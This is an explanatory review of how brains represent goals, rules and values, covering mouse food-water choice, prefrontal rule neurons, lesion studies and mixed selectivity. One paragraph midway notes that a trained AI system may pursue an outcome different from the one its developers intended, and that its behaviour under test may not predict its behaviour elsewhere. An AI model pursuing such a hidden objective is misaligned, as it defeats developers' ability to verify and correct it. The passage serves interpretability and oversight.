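# How brains represent goals and values: prefrontal rules, common-currency signals and distributed circuits

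## Goals, rules and values in the brain, and how they are measured

The neuroscience of goals and values studies how brain activity directs behaviour towards one outcome and away from others. Most animals have several needs at once and can't meet them all at the same time, so something has to settle which need comes first. Aristotle asked whether a person equally hungry and thirsty, placed midway between food and drink, would stay there. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, and the problem became known as Buridan's ass.

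### A mouse between food and water

Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, studied how mice choose between food and water when they need both. They kept the mice short of both, held each mouse's head still and placed a water spout and a spout for salted liquid food at equal distances from its mouth. One odour signalled that both rewards were available, and another that neither was. When both were available, the direction of the mouse's first lick determined which it got. Each session ran for hundreds of trials and ended when the mouse wanted no more of either.

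A mouse that always served its stronger need would drink until hunger overtook thirst and then alternate regularly. The mice did not do this. They stayed with one reward for a long run of trials and then switched abruptly. When the two needs were about equal they repeated their last choice more than 90% of the time, and that last choice predicted the next one better than the size of either need did. Need still had some influence, since relatively thirstier mice chose water more often. (The researchers measured thirst after the fact, as the amount of water a mouse went on to collect before it stopped.)

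To find brain activity that went with these runs, Richman and colleagues recorded from 1,536 sites at once across the frontal and motor cortex, the basal ganglia, the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the midbrain. They looked at the second before each odour arrived, when the mouse could not know when the odour would come or which one it would be. About 20% of the neurons already fired differently depending on the upcoming choice. These neurons were in many regions, and those in the hypothalamus and midbrain carried more information about the choice than those in the cortex. For each neuron, the researchers then subtracted the average activity before food choices from the average before water choices. These differences define a direction in a space with about a thousand dimensions, one per neuron. They call this direction the goal dimension. Activity along it stayed on one side throughout a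 run and crossed quickly to the other at a switch.

Their model treats the state of the brain as a ball on a surface with one well for food and one for water. Hunger and thirst deepen the wells, and the ball moves according to the local slope plus random noise. The mouse's choice depends on where the ball is when the odour comes. The model predicts that a mouse made to wait longer will switch more often even if its needs stay the same, and the mice did. The model requires no separate controller to trigger the switches, and the recordings did not identify a region that controls them, though the probes reached only a small fraction of the brain and may have missed one.

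### Goal, rule, value and policy

This experiment illustrates the differences between four terms that are easily confused. A *goal* is an outcome that an agent organizes its behaviour to bring about. For a mouse in the middle of a drinking run, the goal is water. A *rule* is a mapping from situations to responses that applies in the current context, here "lick after the first odour, hold back after the second". An experimenter could reverse the odours, and so the rule, without changing the mouse's thirst. *Value* is a single number for how good an option is to the agent. The value of water falls as the mouse drinks, even though the spout and the water stay the same. A *policy* is a mapping from situations to actions, for instance "after the first odour, lick left". Unlike the rule, the policy describes what the animal actually does, right or wrong, and it covers the choice between left and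 right, which the rule leaves open.

The last two terms come from reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of learning by trial and error, which neuroscientists and AI researchers share. The theory starts from *reward*, a number attached to each experience. The value of a situation s is the sum of the rewards that the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

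E stands for the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose each drop of water brings a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. The value is then 1.9 for a mouse that will be sated after two drops and 10 for a mouse that could go on drinking forever. An agent can store such values and act on them, or it can learn a policy directly without storing any values.

Whether rewards can capture every goal is an open question. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, instead define a goal as a ranking of possible experiences. Their example is a rat in a maze that prefers one set of paths when hungry and another when thirsty, and can ignore the difference between two paths equally likely to reach food. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, review a proof that rewards depending only on the latest state cannot express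 some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable. If so, a brain could pursue goals without containing a signal that looks like value in the textbook sense. They also point out that utility numbers have no meaning by themselves, since doubling every utility and adding five leaves all preferences unchanged. A neuron's firing rate can therefore count as a value only through the way it orders the options.

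A *devaluation* experiment tests whether an animal is pursuing a goal, without using electrodes. The researcher makes a reward worthless to the animal, for example by letting it eat or drink its fill, and then watches whether it still works for that reward. An animal that was acting for the outcome stops, while one acting from habit continues. Abel and Ho regard this readiness to combine a goal with new knowledge as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

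### The regions involved

The *prefrontal cortex*, the front part of the frontal lobes, helps to keep behaviour in line with current rules and goals. The *orbitofrontal cortex* (OFC) is the part of it above the eyes, where many neurons change their firing with the value or identity of expected rewards. The OFC receives input from the areas for sight, touch, taste and smell (Barack, 2025, *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*). The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC) is the lower middle part, and its activity in human brain scans rises with how much a person values an option. According to the review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, the vmPFC takes input from the OFC and sends output to the *anterior cingulate cortex*, a strip on the inner face of each hemisphere. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* cites earlier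 work finding that the upper part of that strip plays a role in decisions to abandon a goal.

The *striatum*, which lies below the cortex, is the main input structure of the basal ganglia and contributes to habits and value-based choices. The *amygdala*, deep in the temporal lobe, has several roles, including helping animals learn that a tone predicts a shock. In *Food and water intake are regulated by distinct central amygdala circuits*, Fermani, Chang and colleagues (2025) traced eating and drinking to separate circuits within it. Signals about bodily needs enter largely through the *hypothalamus*. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) found that hunger-sensitive neurons there increase dopamine release in response to food and reduce it in response to other rewards.

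Researchers draw the border between the OFC and the vmPFC differently, so claims about the two regions can concern the same tissue. Barack counts a strip along the midline as medial OFC, while the review *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement* places medial OFC inside the vmPFC. The review also suggests that this area may convert different kinds of reward into a common currency, a single scale on which an animal can compare them.

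### What the methods can show

*Single-neuron recording* detects the electrical spikes of individual cells with millisecond precision. It can show that a neuron's firing varies with something, but it is hard to identify what. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an experiment on ripeness in which all the ripe apples happen to be red, so a neuron that responds to colour would seem to respond to ripeness. Similarly, in the mouse experiment, neurons that seemed to predict the next choice might have reflected the last reward, or small movements of the face and body. Richman and colleagues found that the prediction worked as well after unrewarded trials as after rewarded ones. Movements also predicted the choice, but less well than the neurons.

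*Functional magnetic resonance imaging* (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the whole brain without surgery, which is why most human evidence comes from it. Each point in the image pools a very large number of neurons over seconds. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) notes that fMRI can therefore miss signals that are too local or too brief. Positive results are also ambiguous. *Exploring partially shared valuation-related neural responses* found that appealing food and desirable abstract things both engaged medial frontal regions, but it stops short of concluding that the mechanism was the same. Two separate but intermingled sets of neurons would produce the same image.

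In *decoding*, a researcher trains a classifier to predict a variable, such as the coming choice, from recorded activity. Pohl and colleagues express what it estimates as

sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

where H(s) is the uncertainty about the variable s before anyone looks at the activity r, and I(s; r) is the amount by which looking reduces it. If a mouse picks food and water equally often, H(s) is one bit. A decoder that is right 90% of the time, with its errors evenly spread, recovers about 0.53 bits, so sensitivity is at least 0.53. It may be higher, because a better decoder might extract more, and for that reason a comparison of decoding scores does not safely rank brain regions.

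A high decoding score does not show that the brain uses the decoded information. A powerful enough decoder could sort photographs by their content from activity in the retina, as *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* observes, though nobody thinks that is the retina's job. Activity in an area can also track an animal's choices closely without having much influence on them. The introduction to *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* cites experiments in rodents and primates in which the areas whose activity best tracked the animal's choices were not the areas where silencing changed those choices most.

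To show that the brain uses a region's activity for a task, researchers have to interfere with it. A *lesion* permanently destroys tissue, while *inactivation* silences it temporarily, often by optogenetics, in which researchers make neurons sensitive to light and then control them with a laser. The two methods can give different results. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, trained mice to detect faint patterns, then lesioned or silenced the primary visual cortex. After a lesion, the mice did badly at first and largely recovered within about a week, but the damage had also killed neurons in the thalamus, so it was hard to tell which loss caused the remaining deficit. Briefly silencing the cortex on a third of trials severely impaired the mice. When the researchers silenced it for whole sessions instead, performance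 recovered by the first full day, but the deficit reappeared when they went back to brief silencing.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex is *instructive*, meaning that it supplies information the animal normally uses, although other circuits can take over. If it were *permissive*, it would only keep the instructive area working, and mice that had adapted to its absence should no longer have been affected by brief silencing. The prolonged light cut firing by about 76%, so the remaining activity could have helped the mice recover. However, the lesioned mice, which had no such activity, also recovered a good deal.

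*Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* reports that silencing one spot in the cortex also causes mixed changes in the surrounding network, so a deficit may not be due to that spot alone. The absence of a deficit doesn't necessarily mean that an area is uninvolved, either. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, the effects of silencing an area known to matter for seeing motion wore off.

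In *stimulation* experiments, researchers activate neurons and observe the effects. Pohl and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in a monkey's area MT that prefer one direction of motion, and the monkey's reports shifted towards that direction. Richman and colleagues used light to excite neurons that sense thirst in hungry mice. The mice sometimes switched from food to water, and these water choices continued for at least ten seconds after the light went off. In separate sessions, with no spouts or odours present, the same stimulation shifted neural activity along the goal dimension towards water.

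That is good evidence that thirst changes activity along the goal dimension, but weaker evidence that this activity drives the mouse's behaviour. The light acted on the thirst neurons, and thirst might affect behaviour and the widespread activity through separate paths. A direct test would shift activity along the goal dimension without changing thirst, and see whether the mouse's choice changed accordingly.

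### Localized, unified and used

Disputes about goals and values in the brain often conflate three questions, though answering one does not answer the others. The first is whether one identifiable place holds the representation (*localized*), the second is whether its code keeps its meaning across contexts (*unified*), and the third is whether behaviour depends on it (*used*).

This example uses two imaginary neurons, one in the hypothalamus and one in the frontal cortex, recorded while a mouse seeks water or food in two settings, an experimental rig and an open chamber. Firing rates are in spikes per second.

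| | Rig, water | Rig, food | Chamber, water | Chamber, food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothalamic neuron | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cortical neuron | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Sum | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The hypothalamic neuron fires five spikes for food in the rig and for water in the chamber. The cortical neuron has the reverse ambiguity. Their spike counts sum to 12 for water and 8 for food in both settings, so a decoder trained on the sum in the rig would work unchanged in the chamber. The two neurons together therefore carry a single code that neither region contains alone. It is equally possible for a single small region to hold one code for the rig and an unrelated one for the chamber.

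The mouse uses the sum if some motor area adds the two signals and acts on the total. If every later stage responds only to the cortical neuron, only the experimenter has computed the sum. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) makes the general point that calling activity a representation means claiming that other regions read it out, as well as that it contains information.

Pohl and colleagues name two of these properties. A response is *invariant* to context if the context explains no more of the activity once the goal is known, and it is *functional* if later processes use it. They warn against treating a lack of invariance across tasks as a failure, since the brain may represent some things only when a task calls for them. The goal dimension in the mouse is fairly invariant within the range tested. It held steady through trials with either odour, and it responded to thirst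 when there was nothing to lick. But the researchers recalculated it for each session, and always used the same apparatus. Their mice made similar runs of choices when free to move about, but the researchers did not record neural activity in that setting, so they could not tell whether the same code was involved.

The same questions matter in practice to people who want to verify what an AI system pursues. Developers choose the rewards used in training, but training produces a policy spread over a vast number of learned connection strengths, and that policy may work towards a different outcome from the one they intended. If the system had a learned objective stored in one place, an inspector would know where to look, and could alter it and watch whether behaviour changed. A unified objective would allow much the same wherever it was stored, provided that someone could find how it was encoded.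 If the system had a collection of context-bound habits instead, measurements taken during testing would give little assurance about its behaviour elsewhere. This is part of the reason for looking for value signals inside language models, where the gap between finding information and showing that the model uses it is as wide as in brains. Baker and colleagues mention an image-recognition network that was trained only to name objects, yet a simple decoder can read an object's pose from its middle layers.

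## Prefrontal neurons that follow the current rule

Much of the evidence that brains represent rules explicitly comes from monkeys that switch between two rules while the pictures and movements stay the same. If a neuron's firing changes when only the rule has changed, neither the picture nor the movement can explain the difference. But the monkey needs some signal of which rule applies, and the neuron might be responding to that signal instead of the rule.

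### Same or different

Wallis, Anderson and Miller, in *Single neurons in prefrontal cortex encode abstract rules* (2001), designed their cues to avoid this problem. Two monkeys each held a lever while a picture appeared, and a second picture followed after a 1.5-second delay. Under the "same" rule the monkey released the lever if the pictures matched, and under the "different" rule it released the lever if they did not. The rule varied at random from trial to trial, and a brief cue signalled it as the first picture came on. Each rule had two cues, in different senses. For one monkey, a drop of juice or a low tone meant "same", while no juice or a high tone meant "different". A neuron that responded to sound would respond differently to the two tones, whereas a neuron that followed the rule would respond one way to the juice and the low tone, and another way to no juice and the high tone.

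The monkeys responded correctly 70% of the time when a picture was new to them. This was well above chance, so they had learned general rules rather than memorized individual pictures.

The researchers recorded 492 neurons in the dorsolateral (upper outer) and ventrolateral (lower outer) prefrontal cortex and in the OFC. Of these, 200 (41%) fired differently under the two rules, whichever cue had signalled the rule and whichever picture the monkey was remembering. One fired about 25 spikes per second during the delay under the "same" rule and 13 under the "different" rule. About half of the rule neurons fired more for "same" and half for "different", and both kinds were often recorded on the same electrode. Only 14% of all the neurons fired differently depending on the picture. Another 34% responded most to one particular cue, which may reflect its taste, sound or colour.

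Preparation to release the lever can't explain the rule activity, because during the delay the monkey didn't know whether the second picture would match. A difference in difficulty can't explain it either, since error rates under the two rules differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The analysis covered only correct trials, so it doesn't show whether the rule signal was missing or wrong when a monkey made a mistake.

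### The same cue with two meanings

Freund and Braver (2023), in *Neurocomputational Models of Task Representation*, single out an experiment by White and Wise (1999) as an example of how to isolate a rule. A monkey watched four spots of light, one of which would dim so slightly that the monkey had to be looking straight at it to notice. Beforehand, a coloured pattern appeared in one of the four positions. Under the spatial rule, the spot in that position would dim. Under the conditional rule, each pattern stood for a particular spot, wherever the pattern appeared. The same pattern in the same place could therefore mean "look up" under one rule and "look right" under the other.

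Between a third and a half of the task-related prefrontal neurons fired differently under the two rules, depending on the region and the moment in the trial. With each neuron counted once and a stricter statistical test, the shares were 40% in the dorsal region, 37% in the dorsolateral and 46% in the ventral, and the differences between regions were no larger than expected by chance. Neurons that fired more under the conditional rule were more common towards the front of the area sampled, but White and Wise found no separate rule region. Half of a small sample of neurons just behind the prefrontal cortex, in areas involved in planning movements, also fired differently under the two rules. Many prefrontal neurons responded to particular patterns and positions as well as to the rule, in almost every possible combination, a property called mixed selectivity.

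The monkey moved its eyes differently under the two rules, so neurons whose activity reflected eye movements could have appeared to follow the rule. White and Wise therefore checked the eye movements trial by trial. One neuron that fired more under the spatial rule, for instance, still did so when they compared only trials with similar eye movements.

### Greater than and less than

In both experiments, each rule applied to one kind of material. Andreas Nieder's laboratory in Tübingen tested whether a rule neuron still signals the same rule when the material changes. Bongard and Nieder, in *Basic mathematical rules are encoded by primate prefrontal cortex neurons*, had trained monkeys to switch between "greater than" and "less than" when comparing numbers of dots. Eiselt and Nieder, in *Rule Activity Related to Spatial and Numerical Magnitudes*, applied the same two rules to numbers of dots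 and lengths of lines. A monkey might see six dots, then a cue for the rule, then either three or twelve dots. It released a bar if the second number fitted the rule. Each rule had cues from two senses, as in the same/different experiment.

Of 284 prefrontal neurons, 68 (24%) followed the rule regardless of the cue and of the first number or length. The share was far lower in two areas more directly involved in movement, at 6.6% (19 of 289 neurons) in the dorsal premotor cortex and 5.8% (9 of 156) in the cingulate motor areas.

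Eiselt and Nieder call a neuron a *rule generalist* if it followed the rule for both lines and dots. The prefrontal cortex had 23 of these, and 22 of them favoured the same rule for both materials. Of the 284 prefrontal neurons, 54 followed the rule for lines and 37 for dots, so only about seven would be generalists if the two properties were independent (284 × 54/284 × 37/284). The other 45 rule neurons were specialists, with a context-bound code that worked for lines or for dots but not for both. Most rule neurons were therefore specialists, even in the region with the most generalists. A group of specialists could still carry a unified code between them, as the imaginary hypothalamic and cortical neurons did.

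In a later experiment from the same laboratory, *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (Viswanathan, Stein and Nieder, 2024), monkeys judged whether two displays contained the same number of items. Prefrontal activity first represented the numbers and their order. Later it represented the decision, "same" or "different", in a similarly abstract form that did not depend on the numbers or on the movement the monkey was about to make.

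The contrast between prefrontal and premotor cortex is less secure. *From rule to response* (Wallis and Miller, 2003) compared the two areas on a same/different task and, according to Eiselt and Nieder, found stronger and earlier signals in the premotor cortex. Earlier work on number rules from Eiselt and Nieder's own laboratory found similar proportions of rule neurons in the two areas. They suggest that their task drew more on the prefrontal cortex because using two kinds of quantity made it more demanding, or that Wallis and Miller recorded from a lower part of the premotor cortex. If premotor neurons do sometimes signal the rule first, they can't simply be receiving it from the prefrontal cortex.

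### How a rule signal could steer behaviour

Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, proposed *guided activation* as the mechanism by which neurons that represent a rule lead an animal to follow it. In their theory, pathways from perception to action compete when they lead to different actions. The stronger pathway normally wins, and practice strengthens a pathway. The prefrontal cortex matters when the stronger pathway would produce the wrong action. Its neurons maintain a pattern of activity that represents the current goal or rule, and this pattern sends extra excitation, called a *bias signal*, to the pathway that the rule requires. Local inhibition then suppresses the rival pathway, without any direct suppression from the prefrontal cortex.

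Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who sets the trains' route without handling the trains.

Their main example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word that may spell a different colour. Reading is so well practised that the word GREEN in red ink tends to bring out "green". The theory builds on a neural network model of this task that Cohen and colleagues published in 1990. A reduced version with invented numbers shows how it works. Suppose the written word excites its pathway with strength 5 and the ink excites the colour pathway with strength 2. Each pathway passes on only what exceeds a threshold of 4:

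output = max(0, input + bias − 4)

The word pathway receives no bias, so it always contributes 5 − 4 = 1 to the response "green". The model's response therefore depends on the bias to the colour pathway.

| Bias to colour pathway | Support for "green" | Support for "red" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | "green" |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | "green" |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | "red" |

The bias goes to every unit in the colour pathway, because the instruction to name the ink doesn't specify a colour. With a bias of 4, the unit for green ink reaches 0 + 4 − 4 = 0 and contributes nothing, while the unit for red ink reaches 2. The rule signal therefore only makes the colour pathway responsive, and the ink determines the answer.

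The bias also has to last as long as the task. If it fades from 4 to 2, the person goes back to reading the word. Even at 4, "red" leads by only one unit. With the word RED in red ink, it would lead by three, since both pathways would support the same response. If a narrow lead takes longer to settle, this explains why people answer more slowly when word and ink conflict. Long practice at naming colours would strengthen the colour pathway itself. Raising its input from 2 to 6 would let "red" win 2 to 1 with no bias at all. Miller and Cohen use this strengthening to explain why well-practised tasks come to depend less on the prefrontal cortex.

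A theory of this kind would explain little if it needed another controller to choose the rule. Miller and Cohen propose that when an action succeeds, reward signals strengthen the prefrontal pattern that supported it and link that pattern more strongly to the circumstances, so the same circumstances can reactivate it later. Freund and Braver describe a 2005 network by Rougier and colleagues that combined learning with a gate controlling when the prefrontal pattern could change. The network was trained to sort objects by one dimension at a time. Its prefrontal units came to represent whole dimensions, such as shape, instead of single features, such as circles, and it could then sort objects that were not in its training set.

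Miller and Cohen cite direct evidence that signals pass from the prefrontal cortex to sensory areas. Tomita and colleagues (1999) cut the fibres joining the visual areas of a monkey's two hemispheres but left the prefrontal connections intact. When one hemisphere received a cue, visual neurons in the other still signalled the picture that the monkey had learned to associate with the cue, though after a long delay. Cutting the prefrontal connections as well abolished this activity and disrupted the monkey's performance. The signal concerned a remembered picture, so the experiment supports the existence of the route that guided activation requires but doesn't show that rule neurons use it.

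The guided activation theory gives the prefrontal cortex a special job but does not assign each rule its own place there. Miller and Cohen doubt that the prefrontal cortex keeps different kinds of information in separate modules, because complex behaviour depends on the relations between them. They also doubt that it stores every possible rule in advance. People can follow an instruction as arbitrary as winking whenever they hear a nonsense word, so Miller and Cohen suspect that the prefrontal cortex forms new representations as needed.

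### What prefrontal damage does to card sorting

Researchers have long used the Wisconsin card sorting task to test whether behaviour depends on the prefrontal cortex. A person sorts cards by the colour, shape or number of the symbols on them and has to discover the rule from feedback, and the rule changes from time to time. Miller and Cohen cite Milner's 1963 finding that patients with prefrontal damage learned the first rule without much difficulty but could not adapt when it changed. Guided activation accounts for this pattern fairly well, since only the second rule has to compete with a recently practised one.

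Capkova, Ainsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating Frontal Lobe Lesion Induced Deficits in Rule Value Learning*, analysed data from two earlier lesion studies that used a version of the task for monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw a coloured shape and then chose among three others, one of which matched it in colour, one in shape and one in neither. No cue indicated the rule, which changed once the monkey had averaged 85% correct over 20 trials. Sessions had a fixed length, so the number of rule blocks completed measures how well the monkeys coped with the changes. Eighteen monkeys performed the task before and after surgeons removed one of five frontal regions.

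| Region removed | Monkeys | Rule blocks per session before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFC | 3 | 13.1 | 6.0 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 4 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Principal sulcus (a groove in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex) | 4 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| Superior dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (above that groove) | 3 | 13.0 | 13.3 |
| Frontal pole | 4 | 13.8 | 14.0 |

Only the first three lesions impaired the monkeys. Monkeys with any of the five lesions could still match by colour or by shape when the rule stayed the same for a whole session. So the impaired monkeys could follow a rule, but had trouble working out which one applied or sticking to it.

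To separate these possibilities, Capkova and colleagues fitted a reinforcement learning model to the choices. It assigns each rule a value v, which changes after the monkey uses that rule:

new v = v + α(r − v)

Here r is 1 after a reward and 0 after an error, and α is the learning rate, which may differ between rewards and errors. With α at 0.4, a rule with a value of 0.5 rises to 0.7 after a reward and falls to 0.3 after an error. With α at 0.1, the value moves only to 0.55 or 0.45, and the monkey takes longer to abandon an outdated rule. Removing the OFC lowered both learning rates, while removing the anterior cingulate cortex impaired learning from errors in particular. Monkeys without the principal sulcus still updated values normally but were less likely to repeat a correct choice when the rule's value was already well established.

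Capkova and colleagues interpret the principal sulcus result as a failure to hold the rule in memory. *Neuromodulation of Prefrontal Cortex in Non-Human Primates by Dopaminergic Receptors* (Vijayraghavan, Major and Everling, 2017) describes earlier findings consistent with this, in which damage there did more harm when the gap between trials was longer. Guided activation would predict this deficit, yet it was the mildest of the three. The largest followed removal of the OFC, although the surgery may have exaggerated it. The surgeons removed tissue by suction, which can cut fibres passing beneath it. In earlier work, OFC lesions made with a toxin that spares those fibres did not reproduce some of the deficits seen after suction.

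Some of what steers a monkey towards one rule seems to lie outside the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys and humans doing this task tend to favour one dimension, colour or shape, over the other. In *The Role of Primate Prefrontal Cortex in Bias and Shift*, Mansouri, Buckley and colleagues (2020) reasoned that if frontal lobe signals produce this preference, frontal lesions should remove it. They found that the preference did not depend on the prefrontal cortex.

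The effect of a lesion also varies with the task. In *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*, damage to the ventrolateral region impaired monkeys at carrying out a strategy they had learned before surgery. They still adjusted their choices normally when a reward lost its value, which is a test of goal-directed behaviour. In *Dorsolateral prefrontal lesions do not impair tests of scene learning and decision-making*, monkeys without the dorsolateral region performed normally on tests that require the frontal and temporal lobes to work together. Minamimoto, Saunders and Richmond reported in 2010 that monkeys with large prefrontal lesions could still use visual categories they had learned and learn new ones.

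The lesion results also don't match the locations of rule neurons. White and Wise found rule selectivity in 40% of task-related neurons in the dorsal prefrontal cortex, but removing the superior dorsolateral cortex, which overlaps that region, did not impair card sorting. White and Wise's monkey had a coloured spot to indicate the rule, whereas the card-sorting monkeys had to infer it. The card-sorting monkeys also rested for about two weeks after surgery, and other regions may have taken over in that time, much as other circuits did in mice that lost their visual cortex. If so, the removed tissue was not the only tissue that could support the rule. Otherwise, the monkeys did not need that region's rule neurons for card sorting even before surgery.

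## How populations of neurons encode rules and goals

Wallis, Anderson and Miller counted a cell as a rule neuron only if its own firing differed reliably between the two rules. Neurons with weaker preferences fail this test, but a large group of them can signal the rule clearly. Suppose a neuron fires on average one more spike under the "same" rule than under the "different" rule, and its spike count varies from trial to trial with a standard deviation of four. Guesses based on this neuron alone would be right about 55% of the time. If 100 such neurons vary independently, their total spike count differs between the rules by 100 on average, with a standard deviation of only 40, and guesses based on the total would be right about 89% of the time. Real neurons share some of their variability, which makes the gain smaller.

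A *linear decoder* does this kind of sum. It multiplies each neuron's firing by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. Researchers favour linear decoders partly because a single downstream neuron could do roughly the same calculation, using the strengths of its connections as weights.

### Mixed selectivity and the XOR problem

Many of the neurons that White and Wise recorded had *mixed selectivity*, meaning they responded to both the cue and the rule. The mixing can be linear, so that the effects add up. For example, if blue adds three spikes and a square adds two, a blue square adds five. It can also be nonlinear, as in a neuron that fires only for blue squares. Only nonlinear mixing helps when the right answer depends on a combination of features.

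The simplest problem of this kind is *XOR*, short for "exclusive or". Suppose that a blue square and a green diamond each lead to a reward, while a blue diamond and a green square do not. Neither colour nor shape predicts the reward by itself. Suppose also that one neuron fires once for blue (c = 1) and another fires once for a square (s = 1). On a graph with one axis for each neuron, the four stimuli form the corners of a square, with the two rewarded stimuli diagonally opposite, so no straight line separates them from the other two. A linear decoder gives each stimulus the score w₁c + w₂s, so the scores of the two rewarded stimuli add up to w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores of the two unrewarded ones. If both rewarded stimuli scored above the threshold and both unrewarded ones below it, these totals would differ. Adding a neuron with linear mixed selectivity doesn't help, because its firing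 is itself a weighted sum of c and s.

A third neuron that fires only for blue squares (m = 1) solves the problem. The decoder can then use the score 2m − c − s with a threshold of −0.5.

| Stimulus | Reward | c | s | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond | no | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Green square | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Green diamond | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

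The third neuron lifts one corner of the square off the page, so the four points now span three dimensions. The *dimensionality* of a population code is roughly the number of independent directions in which activity varies across conditions. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) measured it by training a linear decoder on every possible split of the conditions into two equal groups and averaging the accuracies. They call this average *shattering dimensionality*. The four stimuli can be split in three ways, by colour, shape or reward, and eight conditions can be split in 35 ways.

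In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues linked dimensionality to behaviour. Monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and later had either to recognize the sequence or to reproduce it with eye movements. Twelve sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions. The researchers could decode each aspect of the task from the prefrontal population even after statistically removing individual neurons' preferences for that aspect. The dimensionality of the activity was close to the maximum, but it collapsed on trials when the monkeys made mistakes. A decoder could still identify the pictures on those trials, so the monkeys had not simply failed to notice them, and the loss was in the nonlinear mixing. This is a correlation, and some other lapse could have caused both the collapse and the mistakes.

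*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a comparable result outside the prefrontal cortex. Mice had to combine two cues using an XOR rule to know which way to turn. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials. Nonlinear mixing therefore also occurs outside the prefrontal cortex, although Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) found it in more neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of monkeys than in their parietal cortex (*More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*).

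Such mixing could arise without learning, because neurons that receive random inputs from colour cells and shape cells will respond to arbitrary combinations of colour and shape. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, compared such models with prefrontal recordings and found that random wiring only partly explained the data.

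### Choosing between two kinds of evidence

If neurons mix relevant and irrelevant signals, a circuit needs some way to act on the relevant one. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, trained two monkeys to judge either the main direction or the main colour of a cloud of drifting red and green dots. A cue indicated which feature to judge, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. On many trials, the motion and colour corresponded to different targets. The researchers recorded 1,402 single neurons and small clusters of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps to direct gaze.

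The recordings didn't fit well with the widely held view that the brain filters out irrelevant evidence in sensory areas, before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. Strong motion that the monkey was supposed to ignore displaced prefrontal activity further than moderate motion that it was supposed to judge, but the ignored motion had almost no effect on the choice. The population had one direction of activity for motion, one for colour and one for the upcoming choice, and these directions stayed largely the same in both contexts. The context changed which kind of evidence moved the activity along the choice direction.

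To find a mechanism that could do this, Mante and colleagues trained an artificial network on the same task and took it apart. The network is *recurrent*, which means that its units feed back on one another. In each context it has a line of nearly stable states that runs from one choice to the other. A pulse of evidence knocks activity off this line, and the feedback then brings it back, but to a different point. Some invented numbers show why that is useful. Say that a pulse of motion pushes activity 1 unit along the line and 1 unit away from it. The final movement along the line is

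1 + k × 1

where k depends on how the feedback returns the activity to the line. In the motion context k is +1, and the pulse moves the network 2 units towards a choice. In the colour context k is −1, so the return journey cancels the push and the motion counts for nothing. The same circuit therefore both selects the evidence and accumulates it.

The recordings support this mechanism less firmly than the network does. In one of the two monkeys, the response to colour looked much like the response to a choice, which is what early filtering predicts. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, later fitted models directly to prefrontal responses and found two mechanisms that performed equally well. One changes the feedback with context, and the other keeps the feedback fixed and slightly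 changes the inputs. The choice direction may not be entirely fixed. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, found that activity first accumulates along a straight path and then begins to rotate.

A change of context can also bias choices without changing how later areas decode the activity. In *The geometry of context-dependent biased decisions during learning*, Nogueira, Esteki and colleagues recorded from monkeys that judged the direction of motion while rewards favoured first leftward and then rightward choices. Changing the rewards shifted prefrontal activity mainly along the direction in activity space that represented accumulated evidence. A decoder with fixed weights and a fixed threshold would therefore favour the more rewarded choice.

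### Cross-condition generalization

A code that keeps every combination distinct is flexible, but what is learned from one combination may not apply to another. For example, if we train a decoder on the three imaginary neurons in the table to predict reward from the blue stimuli only, we can weight each neuron by the difference in its firing between the blue square and the blue diamond. The score is then s + m, which is 2 for the blue square and 0 for the blue diamond, so the natural threshold is 1. The green diamond scores 0, so the decoder wrongly predicts no reward, even though the three neurons together carry enough information to predict reward correctly for all four stimuli.

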